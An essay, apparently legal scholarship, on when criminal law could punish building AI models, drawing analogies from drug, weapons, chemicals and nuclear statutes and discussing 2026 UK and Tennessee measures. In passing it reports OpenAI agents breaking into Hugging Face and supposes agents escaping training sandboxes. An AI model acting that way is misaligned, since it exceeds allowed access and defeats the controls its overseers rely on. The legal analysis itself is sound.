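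A company that makes an unapproved medicine but keeps it in its own warehouse has not committed the offence of distributing it. However, a drug from a factory that ignores good manufacturing practice counts as adulterated, even if the pills themselves are sound. The crime begins when the company ships the pills, but the evidence may come entirely from how it made them. Legislators could design a release offence for AI in the same way, making a developer guilty on release if it had omitted precautions during training.

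Section 355 also provides an exemption for investigational use, which lets companies ship unapproved drugs to the doctors who test them on people. A company must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for the trial and the results of earlier laboratory or animal tests, and the agency can halt the trial. Without the exemption, nobody could collect the evidence needed for approval.

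The law on analogues recognizes the same exemption, but only for a particular person and only to the extent that this person's conduct complies with it. A separate exclusion covers substances not intended for human consumption before the exemption takes effect. A researcher can therefore study a new relative of a controlled drug in the laboratory, and later in a trial, without committing the crime of drug manufacturing. Someone who took samples from the trial and sold them at a nightclub would lose this protection.

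SB 1047's exception for "reasonable evaluation" was looser than the medicines exemption, because a developer could have used it without permission and a court would have had to decide afterwards what was reasonable. If AI law had copied the medicines exemption, the legal question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would have been whether the company had followed an approved plan for containing them. Such a plan is easier for a developer to obey than a standard of reasonableness, and a breach is easier for a prosecutor to prove. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers in a drug trial consent to the risk, unlike the people whose computers a model may attack.

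Criminal penalties under the drug statute are fairly light. A first violation normally carries at most a year in prison, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused knew about the defect. Section 333 of the U.S. Code relaxes this strict liability for traders who received the product in good faith and have a signed guarantee from the supplier.

Prosecutions under section 331 are also rare. For fiscal year 2026, TRAC Reports, which tracks federal enforcement, showed only 32 prosecutions beside the text of that section, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* (2009), compared with 8,448 beside section 841, *Prohibited acts A* (2009). The figures may be incomplete, and there are far more drug dealers than drug companies. The FDA also rarely needs a prosecutor to keep a medicine off the market, because it can inspect factories and refuse approval.

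### Does the comparison work for AI models?

Drug law can punish production so severely because a listed drug is easy to identify. Heroin is the same molecule whoever makes it, and it is a controlled substance however securely it is stored. The government listed it long after doctors and the police had learned what it did. No comparable laboratory test of a model's weights can show whether the model is dangerous. Testers have to try the model on many tasks, and they may miss an ability that a skilled user later brings out. Even with identical weights, one company's model might be much more dangerous than another's, because the companies could differ in how they restrict access, block harmful requests and guard against theft.

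A model's recipe is also a poorer guide to the product, because developers cannot reliably forecast dangerous abilities. The comparison with Piesak is better when a company repeats the methods that produced an earlier dangerous model and uses more computing power. That company has something like a tested recipe, and "reasonable cause to believe" would fairly describe its state of mind. But it still does not know which safeguards will work on the new model.

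Models also vary in how dangerous they are. Drug law measures degree by weight, and a threshold of 10^26 operations is similar because anyone with the records can check it. But while 100 grams of heroin contain a hundred times as many doses as one gram, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power is not a hundred times as dangerous, and may be safer than its predecessor if the developer has improved its safeguards.

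Legislators could borrow from the analogue rules and prohibit models that perform at least as well as a known dangerous model on tests of, say, hacking ability, instead of counting operations. The limited duty exemption in the spring drafts of SB 1047 used this method in reverse, to identify safe models. Comparing structure, which is half of the chemical test, would be useless because dangerous and harmless models often have the same basic design. Comparing performance requires a model to test, so it could support a trigger at completion or release, but not at the start of training.

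One reason to act earlier on AI than on drugs is that a single release or theft of a model's weights can do permanent damage. The weights can be copied repeatedly without being used up, whereas a batch of heroin runs out and each new batch needs more ingredients.

The strength of the comparison therefore depends on the trigger. A release trigger most resembles the medicines statute, because both cover products that are usually beneficial and whose risks become clear through testing and can be reduced by controlling their use. Releasing a model that the developer knew to be dangerous would be closer to distributing a controlled substance, and could justify a much heavier sentence than releasing one without the required tests.

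A crime that begins when training is complete resembles two drug offenses, manufacture and possession with intent to distribute. Manufacture is the weaker analogy, because *McFadden* requires knowledge and a developer may not know what it has made until it tests the finished weights. Possession continues over time, so a developer that had no guilty knowledge when training ended could become guilty later if it read the test results and still kept the model, intending to release it. Legislators would need to exempt research on dangerous models, as drug law exempts investigational use.

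With a start trigger, the crime would resemble an attempt or a listed-chemicals offence if it depended on what the developer expected the model to become. Piesak wanted ecstasy, but a frontier developer usually wants a capable model and hopes that it will be safe. The law of attempt would not cover that developer, because it requires an intention to create the danger, and carelessness is not enough. A "reasonable cause" standard could cover the developer, but a jury would then have to judge a forecast that experts may dispute.

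The better comparison is the manufacture of controlled medicines without authorisation. The contents list of the U.S. Code (2023) includes registration requirements and production quotas for lawful manufacturers of controlled substances. A registered company may produce opioids for hospitals, while an unregistered one commits a serious crime by making the same pills to the same standard. An AI statute could likewise forbid training above a threshold without a licence or required safeguards, and the prosecutor would not have to predict anything about the model. A developer that knew its planned run was over the threshold would also have the knowledge that *McFadden* requires. However, long sentences for unlicensed drug production are acceptable because everyone already knows what opioids do, and the AI statute could not rely on similar knowledge about the model.

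## When does the law punish making a dangerous thing before anyone is harmed?

Drug law lets some companies make dangerous products because patients need them. Congress has made it a serious crime to create a few kinds of weapons, even if nobody ever sells or uses them. A company may make a new industrial chemical but must notify the government first. Whether punishment should begin when a dangerous thing is made is a question for criminal law theory, which has long dealt with people who prepare crimes or risk other people's lives.

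### Weapons that private citizens may not make

U.S. law forbids creating, possessing or transferring biological weapons (18 U.S.C. § 175), atomic weapons (42 U.S.C. § 2122) and variola, the virus that causes smallpox (18 U.S.C. § 175c). Under all three statutes, an attempt or conspiracy carries the same prison term as the full crime.

| Weapon | Acts of creation | Mental element | Exemption | Prison term |
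|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Develop, produce | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Medical, protective, research and other peaceful work | Any term up to life |
| Smallpox virus | Produce, engineer, synthesize | Knowledge, whatever the purpose | Work by or under the Secretary of Health and Human Services | 25 years to life |
| Atomic | Participate in development, manufacture, produce | Knowledge, whatever the purpose | The government's own weapons programme | 25 years to life |

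The biological weapons offence depends on purpose because vaccine makers also grow dangerous microbes. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence that does not require prosecutors to prove a hostile plan. It carries up to ten years in prison and covers anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent whose type or quantity has no reasonable peaceful justification.

The smallpox offence applies whatever the maker's purpose. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, and the only official stocks of the virus are in two repositories. Congress found that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to make the virus without government authority. A scientist at a private laboratory who synthesised it without that authority, even to develop a better vaccine, would therefore face at least 25 years in prison.

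Congress applied this finding to atomic weapons in the same 2004 Act. It added the words "participate in the development of", so an engineer can now commit the crime by working on a bomb that nobody finishes. It also raised the penalty in section 2272 of the U.S. Code. Before then, a willful breach carried at most ten years in prison, unless the accused meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

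The Sanders–Casar bill compares advanced AI with nuclear weapons, but a ban on private nuclear weapons is easy to justify because companies have no lawful use for them, while millions of people use frontier models for ordinary work. The main biological weapons offence fits no better, because it requires a hostile purpose, which a developer who wants to sell a useful product lacks. The lesser biological weapons offence is more promising. A similar law could punish a company for keeping a model whose ability to design pathogens went far beyond what its stated purpose justified. But prosecutors would need test results to prove that ability, so the offence could not begin at the start of training.

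Civil nuclear power is a better guide to a start trigger. Section 2131 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to build a nuclear production facility or reactor without a licence, and a willful breach normally carries up to ten years in prison. Section 2273 adds an offence for directors, officers and employees of firms that build licensed reactors or supply their parts. They are guilty if they knowingly and willfully break a rule or licence condition, and the breach significantly impairs a basic component or could have done so if nobody had noticed. They can be guilty even if the reactor has never been switched on. The fine is up to $25,000 for each day of the violation, and a court can send the offender to prison.

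An AI law could similarly punish a manager who knowingly disabled a required sandbox during training. The prosecutor would have to prove the breach and its likely effect on that safeguard, but not what the finished model could do. The comparison is weaker on the science because nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves prevent a meltdown, while AI developers are much less sure which precautions would contain a highly capable model.

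The government can act even earlier with a civil injunction. Under section 177 of the U.S. Code, it may ask a court to forbid mere preparation to make a biological weapon. Section 175 does not make preparation alone a crime, so only people who have gone further can be imprisoned. SB 1047 similarly allowed court orders, but not fines, against breaches that had not yet put anyone at risk.

### Notice before manufacture or before marketing

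Most new chemicals are useful, and nobody knows all their hazards at first. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before it starts to manufacture a new chemical. A 1979 European directive applied to substances "placed on the market" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(1976)433*, 1979). Companies had to give notice at least 45 days before marketing, according to iTeh's catalogue summary, *79/831/EEC*. A British minister told Parliament that companies would first have to investigate the substance's possible hazards (Hansard, 1981).

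In 1984 the GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the American and European systems in *Assessment of New Chemical Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Under the American rule, EPA could require protective clothing before any factory worker handled a new chemical. The rule also covered polymers, which are long-chain molecules such as plastics, and intermediates, which are made and used up in producing something else. The European notice rules exempted both, though together they made up 59 per cent of the chemicals EPA reviewed. By September 1983 EPA had reviewed about 2,900 chemicals. It had imposed or negotiated controls on 163, and companies had withdrawn another 24 while the agency was considering controls.

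But EPA's evidence was poor. Companies had to report what they knew but did not have to run tests. In one congressional study, nearly half of the notices contained no toxicity information, and about 83 per cent had no test data on the effects of long-term exposure. EPA filled the gaps with structural analysis, which predicts how a chemical will behave from its resemblance to known ones. European officials objected that a small change in structure can greatly alter a chemical's effects.

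EPA also judged only the use that the company described. Once production began, anyone could make the chemical in any quantity for any purpose unless the agency had made a special rule for it, and by September 1983 it had not finalised any such rule. Much of the early work was on chemicals not yet in production, since companies had started to manufacture only 1,124 of the 3,012 they had told the agency about.

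The European rule produced better evidence. A company had to submit a standard set of tests, which cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and governments could demand more as annual sales passed 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. But notice came too late to protect the workers who first made the chemical, and a company could sell up to a tonne without the full tests. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/32/EEC* (1992) kept marketing as the trigger for notice.

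Early notice had some effect despite the missing tests. By June 2005, EPA's reviews had led to precautions of some kind for more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, according to GAO. The reviews largely excluded older chemicals. When they began in 1979, companies were already selling about 62,000 of the 72,000 chemicals on a later EPA list, GAO reported. An AI law that applied only to new training runs would likewise not cover any model that already existed.

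EPA's structural analysis resembles a developer's forecast of what a model will be able to do, and the European tests resemble an evaluation of the finished model. The two kinds of evidence can support each other. A workshop of the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, recommended checking EPA's predictions against chemicals with extensive test data, according to a document that EPA (2015) archived. AI regulators could likewise compare forecasts made before training with later test results, which would give a court some basis for deciding how much weight a forecast deserved.

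Congress has since strengthened the American rule. Under section 2604 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company may not begin production until EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risk. If the agency has too little information to evaluate the chemical, it must prohibit or limit production as far as necessary to prevent unreasonable risk. If EPA only limits production, the company may be able to start while it runs the tests.

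A knowing and willful breach of the Act is a crime under section 2615, normally punishable by up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to 15 years if the offender knows that the breach puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The basic offence requires no proof that the chemical is toxic. Legislators could copy this arrangement for a crime that begins when training starts, with a light penalty for training without notice and a severe one for knowingly endangering people.

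### When does preparation become an attempt?

The law of attempt punishes people for trying to commit a further crime, so it depends much more on what they intended than the chemicals law does, which punishes a company for breaking a rule. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Section 5.01 of the code contains the "substantial step" test that the court applied to Piesak, the pharmacy student who tried to make ecstasy.

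Under the Code, a step is substantial only if it strongly corroborates the accused's criminal purpose. Examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place chosen for the crime, and possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances. Older tests focused on how much the accused still had to do, while the Code gives more weight to what they have already done and what it shows about their intentions.

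Starting a frontier training run is a large step towards a capable model, but it is evidence only that the developer intends to make one. Suppose, however, that a statute prohibited the release of any model that failed a set of safety tests, and emails showed that executives expected their next model to fail and had decided to release it anyway. A prosecutor could then argue that training the model was already an attempt to release it illegally. The argument would be stronger once the model had failed the tests and the company had set a launch date. A release offence can therefore create some liability before release on its own, but not for a developer who was merely careless.

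Legislators can also create preparatory offences that do not require a substantial step. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism, if the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so, and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, but they are wary of offences that begin this early. People preparing a crime may still decide not to commit it, and the law should treat them as capable of that decision. Ashworth and Zedner want such offences to be precisely defined, to require real fault, and to carry sentences that reflect how far the accused still was from causing harm. The smallpox statute is hard to reconcile with the last condition, because its 25-year minimum sentence applies to both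 attempt and production.

Their concern about future choices is a good reason not to justify a crime that begins when training starts by what the developer might do on release. A company that has just begun pretraining still has months to test the model, add safeguards or abandon the launch. But if the law requires secure storage and a reliable sandbox during training, a company that starts without them has already made the choice the law would punish.

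### What makes a crime of risk fair?

Developers rarely want a disaster, so the law on risk-taking fits their conduct better than the law on attempt. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that places, or may place, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code makes the offence a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison.

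This offence would cover few training runs. Section 211.2 applies only to danger of death or serious injury, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face threatened a company's computers. Because a model is harmless when pretraining starts, a prosecutor would have to treat the whole run as one dangerous course of conduct and prove that the developer foresaw the danger. The case is easier after training if tests show that the model can help build a biological weapon and the company leaves it on a poorly secured server, and easier still if the company releases the model.

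Even then, a jury would have to decide whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is "substantial". The Code sets no figure, and the answer depends partly on why the person ran the risk. A one per cent chance of killing thousands of people could well qualify, even though a one per cent chance of breaking someone's arm in a football match would not.

A legislature can avoid arguments about the risk in each case by prohibiting a type of conduct that is usually dangerous. Speeding, for example, is an offence even on an empty road. In *Answering for Crime*, Antony Duff (2007) thinks the state may punish even an expert driver who can break the limit safely, because it is arrogant to claim a personal exemption from a rule that protects everyone and that everyone else must obey. A lab that skipped a mandatory security measure because it trusted its own judgement would be in much the same position.

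But Duff's argument works only if the rule is well designed. A speed limit is fair because speeding is generally dangerous, and the police have a long record of accidents as evidence. Nobody yet knows what share of training runs above 10^26 operations would be dangerous without extra safeguards. This uncertainty matters less for light duties than for long prison sentences, because an unnecessary security check burdens a developer far less than a conviction.

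Douglas Husak (2008), in *Overcriminalization*, sets stricter conditions for crimes of risk. The risk must be substantial, and the state must also be entitled to punish a person who caused the harm deliberately. The law must actually reduce the risk, and the accused must be culpable in relation to the eventual harm, not only for breaking a rule. Mass casualties are clearly a harm the state may punish. It is less certain that a crime that begins when training starts would reduce the risk, since a developer might move its training to another country. Husak's culpability requirement also counts against prison when a company merely forgot to file a document. The requirement would be easier to satisfy if the prosecutor had to prove that executives knew what a safeguard was for and chose to train without it.

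Another difficulty arises when the harm depends on someone else's decision. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch (2011), in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs*, argue that it is generally unfair to blame one person for what another freely chooses. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing, but it may become responsible if it involves itself in the customer's plan, for example by knowingly helping. Duff draws a related distinction between direct endangerment, in which harm could follow without further wrongdoing, and indirect endangerment, in which someone would have to do wrong first.

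This distinction should affect when the crime begins. An agent that escapes its sandbox during training endangers people directly, because no human criminal has to act. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for that danger from the moment the agent can cause harm, which may be long before training ends. A model that could teach somebody to make nerve gas is dangerous mainly because a user or a thief might misuse it. That danger is indirect and stays fairly small while the company keeps the model secure, so it is a better reason to punish release, or to require the company to protect the weights against theft, than to punish the start of training.

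The smallpox statute makes possessing the virus a grave crime, even though a vial in a locked freezer is also an indirect danger. Congress could ban private possession and lose almost nothing of value, because it had found no legitimate private use. A ban on training capable models would sacrifice large benefits, so the case for it needs stronger evidence of danger.

### The developer who stops a run midway

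Suppose a developer starts a training run without the safeguards the law requires. Halfway through, a checkpoint turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking, and the developer stops. The law should encourage stopping, but a rule that simply makes it a crime to start the run would not do so.

Under the Model Penal Code's defence of renunciation, people who abandon a planned crime, or prevent it, escape conviction for attempt if their change of mind was voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if they stopped because they had become more likely to get caught or because the crime had become more difficult. It is not complete if they were only waiting for a better moment or had chosen a similar target instead. Piesak threw away some of her chemicals after the police called her, so her change of mind would probably not have counted as voluntary. Several federal appeals courts have refused to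 recognise the defence, and English law does not allow it for attempts.

Supporters of the defence argue that people who abandon a crime of their own accord are less dangerous than those whom the police have to stop. The prospect of acquittal also gives people a reason to abandon it. A developer who stopped in alarm at the checkpoint would have a good claim on both grounds. A developer who stopped because an employee had threatened to call the regulator, or who only paused the run until attention faded, would not.

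However, renunciation is a defence to an attempt, not to a completed offence, and under a start trigger the developer has completed the offence on the first day. Similarly, a burglar who breaks into a house to steal but leaves empty-handed out of remorse is still guilty of burglary. Stopping might lead to a lighter sentence, but executives who already face conviction may see little reason to stop, especially if the unfinished model is worth billions of dollars.

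Any statute with a start trigger should therefore include its own version of the defence. It should require the developer to stop promptly, secure the checkpoints and report the breach. Deleting the checkpoints should not be enough, because that would destroy the evidence. The spring draft of SB 1047 had a narrower protection for companies that reported a good-faith error about their exemption, but it would not have helped a developer who knowingly broke the rules and then changed their mind. The defence should not excuse harm the model caused before the run stopped.

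Daily fines would give firms a further incentive to comply. The maximum fine for the nuclear construction offence applies to each day of violation, so a firm can limit the total at any point by correcting the violation. An AI statute could likewise set a maximum fine for each day of unsafe training.

Under a completion or release trigger, a developer who stops midway through training needs no special defence, because it has not committed the offence. Under a release trigger, it could stop even after training and testing. But both triggers would also let a careless developer run the same risks during training, provided it stopped in time.

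### Vague definitions and deterred research

American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. The smallpox statute seemed safe from this objection because its definition included a numerical threshold. It covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and "any derivative" of the variola major virus that has more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of variola major or the milder variola minor.

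The 85 per cent threshold was a problem because scientists disagreed about how to measure genetic similarity and how these viruses had evolved. By one method, harmless relatives such as vaccinia, which manufacturers use to make smallpox vaccine, might exceed it. A federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repeal in 2006, warning that the statute could make vaccine research a crime. The health department also feared that the threat of prosecution would deter useful work, and asked for a legal opinion.

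The Justice Department replied in July 2008, more than three years after Congress passed the statute. *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that a "derivative" must be made by people from variola major or its components, so the law did not cover vaccinia and other natural relatives. The opinion relied on dictionaries, on verbs such as "engineer" and "synthesize", and on the statute's stated purpose of controlling weapons with no legitimate private use.

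The Justice Department also pointed out that the offence requires knowledge, and that nobody could knowingly possess a natural descendant of variola because scientists had not identified one. This was a weaker reply, since a new genetic study might have identified one at any time. A knowledge requirement protects people who are mistaken about the facts, but it does much less for people who know the facts and cannot tell whether the law covers their conduct.

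AI developers would often be in that second position. A threshold of 10^26 operations is clearer than 85 per cent of a gene sequence, but a duty to have "adequate safeguards" is far less clear than either. A developer could know every detail of its precautions and still have to guess whether a jury would find them adequate. The best answer is to require an approved plan, as in a drug trial, and make it a crime to knowingly depart from it. The smallpox exemption works similarly, because researchers under the Health Secretary's authority do not have to guess.

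Research raises a further problem, because AI safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to behave badly so that they can learn to detect or correct the behaviour. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the law that created the biological weapons offence stated that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful research. This helps, but it does not settle which projects count as peaceful, so a start trigger for AI would need a proper exemption for research.

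An exemption that is too broad can make a law hard to enforce. The chemicals law let companies make small quantities for research without applying to anyone. In 1983 EPA planned to prosecute several companies for using a new chemical without giving notice, and they replied that much of the use was research. EPA had no clear definition of research to rebut them. It settled for $139,000 after seeking $1 million, according to GAO. Frontier labs could make the same claim about nearly every training run, since almost everything they do before release is research and development.

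The same law treated test marketing more strictly. A company had to apply for an exemption, show that the test would pose no unreasonable risk, and accept any conditions EPA imposed. Because companies had to apply, inspectors knew which ones to visit. Of the 43 inspections in the new chemicals programme up to September 1982, 39 checked compliance with these test marketing exemptions.

Legislators could combine the two approaches for AI by requiring permission only for research runs above a computing threshold. This would delay some valuable work, and the exempt small experiments could occasionally be dangerous. But the number of applications should be manageable because only a few companies train frontier models. By comparison, the EPA received 1,301 notices in fiscal year 1983 and reviewed new chemicals with the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff. Each AI application would take much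 longer to assess, however.

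## Who has tried to make building an AI model a crime?

In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States considered four measures that would make it a crime to build certain AI models, even if nobody released them. The UK Parliament passed one, against software made to create images of child sexual abuse (CSA), and rejected another, against unsafe chatbots. Tennessee replaced a proposed felony with a study. A ban on superintelligent AI is still only a proposal in Congress.

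| Measure | Acts covered | Mental element | Longest prison term | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK image-generator offence | Make, adapt, possess, supply, offer to supply | A forbidden purpose; ignorance is a defence to possession and supply, but not to making | 5 years | Became law in April 2026, but did not take effect at once |
| UK chatbot offences | Create, supply, make available | None stated, but reasonable steps are part of a defence | 5 years | The Lords voted for them in March 2026; the Commons rejected them in April |
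| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Train | Knowledge | 60 years | Became a study requirement in May 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Develop, deploy | None stated in the sponsors' summary | 20 years | Announced in September 2026 |

The image-generator offence and the Tennessee bill base guilt on what the developer meant the model to do, while the proposed ban on superintelligence bases it on how capable the model is. This difference largely determines how early a prosecutor could prove the crime.

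### A generator made for abuse

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" CSA images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers both a file of model weights and a website that runs the model for customers. The Act creates nearly identical offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

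The word "adapt" will probably matter more than "make", because few offenders can afford to train an image model from scratch, but they can download an ordinary one and fine-tune it. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the images were already illegal but the fine-tuned models were not. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 did not take effect immediately because ministers had to choose a start date.

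The offence is committed roughly when fine-tuning is complete, since a person who has only just begun has not yet adapted anything. But the English law of attempt covers acts that are "more than merely preparatory", and running the training program would very likely qualify. The police could therefore arrest someone partway through a run and expect a conviction for attempt.

An earlier government draft, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, made it an offence to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator". The final wording attaches the purpose directly to the act of making, which makes it harder to argue that a program was not a generator because it never worked properly.

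People accused of possession or supply have defences that makers do not. Those accused of possession have a defence if they prove that they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Those accused of either possession or supply have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The lack of these defences is less harsh on makers than it looks, because the prosecution must already prove that the maker built the generator for the forbidden use, which hardly anyone could do by accident.

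A harder case is the employee who prepares data for such a project without knowing its aim. English courts usually presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind, so they would probably acquit the employee. But a prosecutor could point out that Parliament gave suppliers a defence of ignorance and chose not to give one to makers.

If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to or connived at it is guilty too. British nationals and companies can also be guilty of making a generator abroad. A similar rule for frontier AI would give British developers less reason to move their training abroad, but it would not cover foreign companies that train their models abroad.

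Police investigators, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, are exempt when acting in the course of their work. AI companies are not on that list, although they may need to check whether their own models can produce such images. A separate clause covers testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised in advance. In a debate on 2 March, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a minister said this clause would let providers look for weaknesses in their models' safeguards.

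The offence does not cover a general-purpose model that somebody misuses to create CSA images, because its makers did not build it for that purpose. Peers complained about this repeatedly in the March debate, a few weeks after users of the Grok chatbot had made sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said the bill did not address general-purpose models that users could easily manipulate. Lord Russell called purpose-built generators "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but neither peer gave figures for how many CSA images came from each kind of tool.

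Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed to fill the gap with Amendment 209. According to an explanatory note in the UK Parliament papers, the government had agreed to let providers of other generative models assess this risk, and the amendment would require them to. They would also have had to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. This was a safeguards offence rather than a ban on capable models. One peer asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did them badly. The government said its own plan to extend online safety regulation was better, and the amendment lost by 121 votes to 145, according to the UK Parliament voting record.

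A related offence in the Act covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply software that creates fake intimate images of people. Osborne Clarke does not list possession among the prohibited acts, so police who found the software on someone's computer would apparently have to show that the owner had made, adapted, supplied or offered to supply it.

### Chatbots that say forbidden things

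Two weeks after losing that vote, Kidron won a larger one. On 18 March the Lords backed her proposal on terrorism and chatbots by 203 votes to 148, as de Wolfe reported for the broadcaster LBC. Its text, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), contained three offences:

- creating, supplying or making available a chatbot that produces certain content, including tactics for terrorism or "real world violence";
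- creating, supplying or making available a chatbot without assessing the risk that it will produce such content;
- identifying that risk and failing to take steps against it before public release.

The third of these applies only at release. The other two could apply earlier because they include the word "create", but probably not during pretraining. The definition of a chatbot required a system designed to respond like a human being or hold human-like conversations, and developers usually train a model to do this only after pretraining.

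The offence of failing to assess the risk is the most useful precedent for frontier AI. A prosecutor would have needed to prove only that a chatbot existed and that nobody had assessed it, not that it was dangerous or that its makers had a bad purpose. But the clause set no standard for the assessment, so a single careless page might have been enough. It also set no deadline, so a company that finished its chatbot one day and planned to assess it the next would technically have committed an offence in between.

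The offence based on content was much too broad. Kidron cited research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks. This was a strong argument for doing something, but it also implied that the creators of most of the chatbots in the study would be criminals under her clause unless they had a defence. Another clause covered any chatbot that produced illegal content, or that showed a child content "detrimental to equality of treatment", a phrase it did not define. General-purpose chatbots answer so many questions that nearly all of them will sometimes give a forbidden answer.

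None of the offences stated a mental element. Lord Clement-Jones gave a reason in a speech that Parallel Parliament also transcribes: "A bot does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it." He worried that companies would escape regulation because a machine has no guilty mind. That is a sensible reason to disregard the chatbot's intent, but it doesn't justify ignoring what its developers knew.

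The proposals did give careful developers some protection. The amendments listed in the UK Parliament papers included a defence for testing a chatbot to make sure it complied with the law. Another defence applied if the accused had taken reasonable steps to avoid the offence, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report bad content. As in Slabe's proposal for companies that fail to prevent harm, the accused had to prove this. Requiring a reporting system makes sense for a public product but not for a model still inside the company.

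Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, asked whether the person sent to prison would be the engineer who developed the chatbot, the employee who pressed the button to publish it, the chief executive or an investor. He also asked whether Apple would be guilty of supplying any chatbot in its App Store. Another of Kidron's amendments partly answered the first question, since directors and managers would be guilty if they consented to the company's offence or connived at it. It was less clear whether engineers would be guilty, since an engineer does help to create a chatbot in the ordinary sense. Apple would also have less protection than under the image-generator offence, which has a defence for suppliers who had no cause for suspicion.

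One of the risk-assessment rules, for companion chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, contained an error that reversed its meaning. An adequate assessment had to ensure that the chatbot's language suggested that the relationship "is or should be exclusive of other relationships", when Kidron presumably wanted the opposite. She had offered to improve the wording with the government, but such a mistake would matter far more in an offence that carries five years in prison than in regulatory guidance.

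Kidron mainly argued that existing law leaves victims with nobody to pursue, because the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person and the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints. The government agreed that chatbots could harm children but preferred regulation. Its own amendment gave ministers power to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content. Ofcom can fine companies under that Act.

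The Commons rejected the proposals to criminalise developers on 14 April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The Commons offered a report by the end of 2026 on the progress of the new regulations. Kidron called this "process, not action" in the final debate (Parallel Parliament transcript). On 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on the offences and lost by 115 votes to 121 (UK Parliament voting record).

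The narrow defeat suggests that the idea could return. Speeches on both sides were mostly about children and extremists already using chatbots, and the harms they described all depended on a user having access. For those harms, making it an offence to "create" as well as to supply added little.

### The Tennessee felony that became a study

Tennessee State Senator Becky Massey introduced Senate Bill 1493 in December 2025. It is the only one of the four measures that prohibited training itself. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* counts eight forbidden practices, including knowingly training AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, to act as someone's companion, or to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user".

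Each would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder. Tennessee's sentencing code sets a prison term of 15 to 60 years for that class, depending largely on the offender's record. Someone who trained a chatbot to comfort lonely people could therefore have received a longer sentence than someone who made a CSA image generator in England.

The National Law Review objected that the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would criminalise ordinary features of nearly every major chatbot. It quoted a clause against training AI to simulate a human being in "appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". That clause could arguably cover a polite customer-service assistant that says "I'm sorry to hear that". The bill also defined artificial intelligence broadly, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives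 people have set.

But the prosecutor's task would have been fairly simple. Developers who want a chatbot to be a good companion put that aim in writing. They collect examples of sympathetic conversations, measure how long users keep talking, and instruct the people who grade the chatbot's answers to prefer warm ones. All of these records exist before release, and some exist before training begins.

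It is less clear when the crime would have been complete, because a court could read "train" in two ways. Someone who has spent a week teaching a dog to bite has certainly been training it, but most people would say they have trained it to bite only if the training worked. If "train" covers the process, the felony would have begun with the first relevant training step, which would make it a true start trigger. If "train" requires success, the prosecutor would have had to show that the model had learned the behaviour.

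The word "knowingly" also raised the question of what a developer had to know. A developer might train a model to be agreeable and know, from research or complaints, that agreeable models sometimes encourage people who talk about suicide. That is different from training the model *to* encourage suicide. A research plan from the State of Tennessee (2026) blurs this distinction by describing the original bill as a ban on knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause" various harms. Such a ban would be far wider, since any developer of a chatbot knows that it might cause harm.

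Neither version became law. Both houses passed the bill on 23 April 2026 and it took effect on 22 May, but by then it only required a state advisory commission to study AI and report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The bill kept its number throughout, which has caused confusion. Legilist's *SB 1493* lists the bill as "enacted" above a summary that still describes a Class A felony, so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that training a companion chatbot is now a crime in Tennessee.

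### A ban on superintelligence

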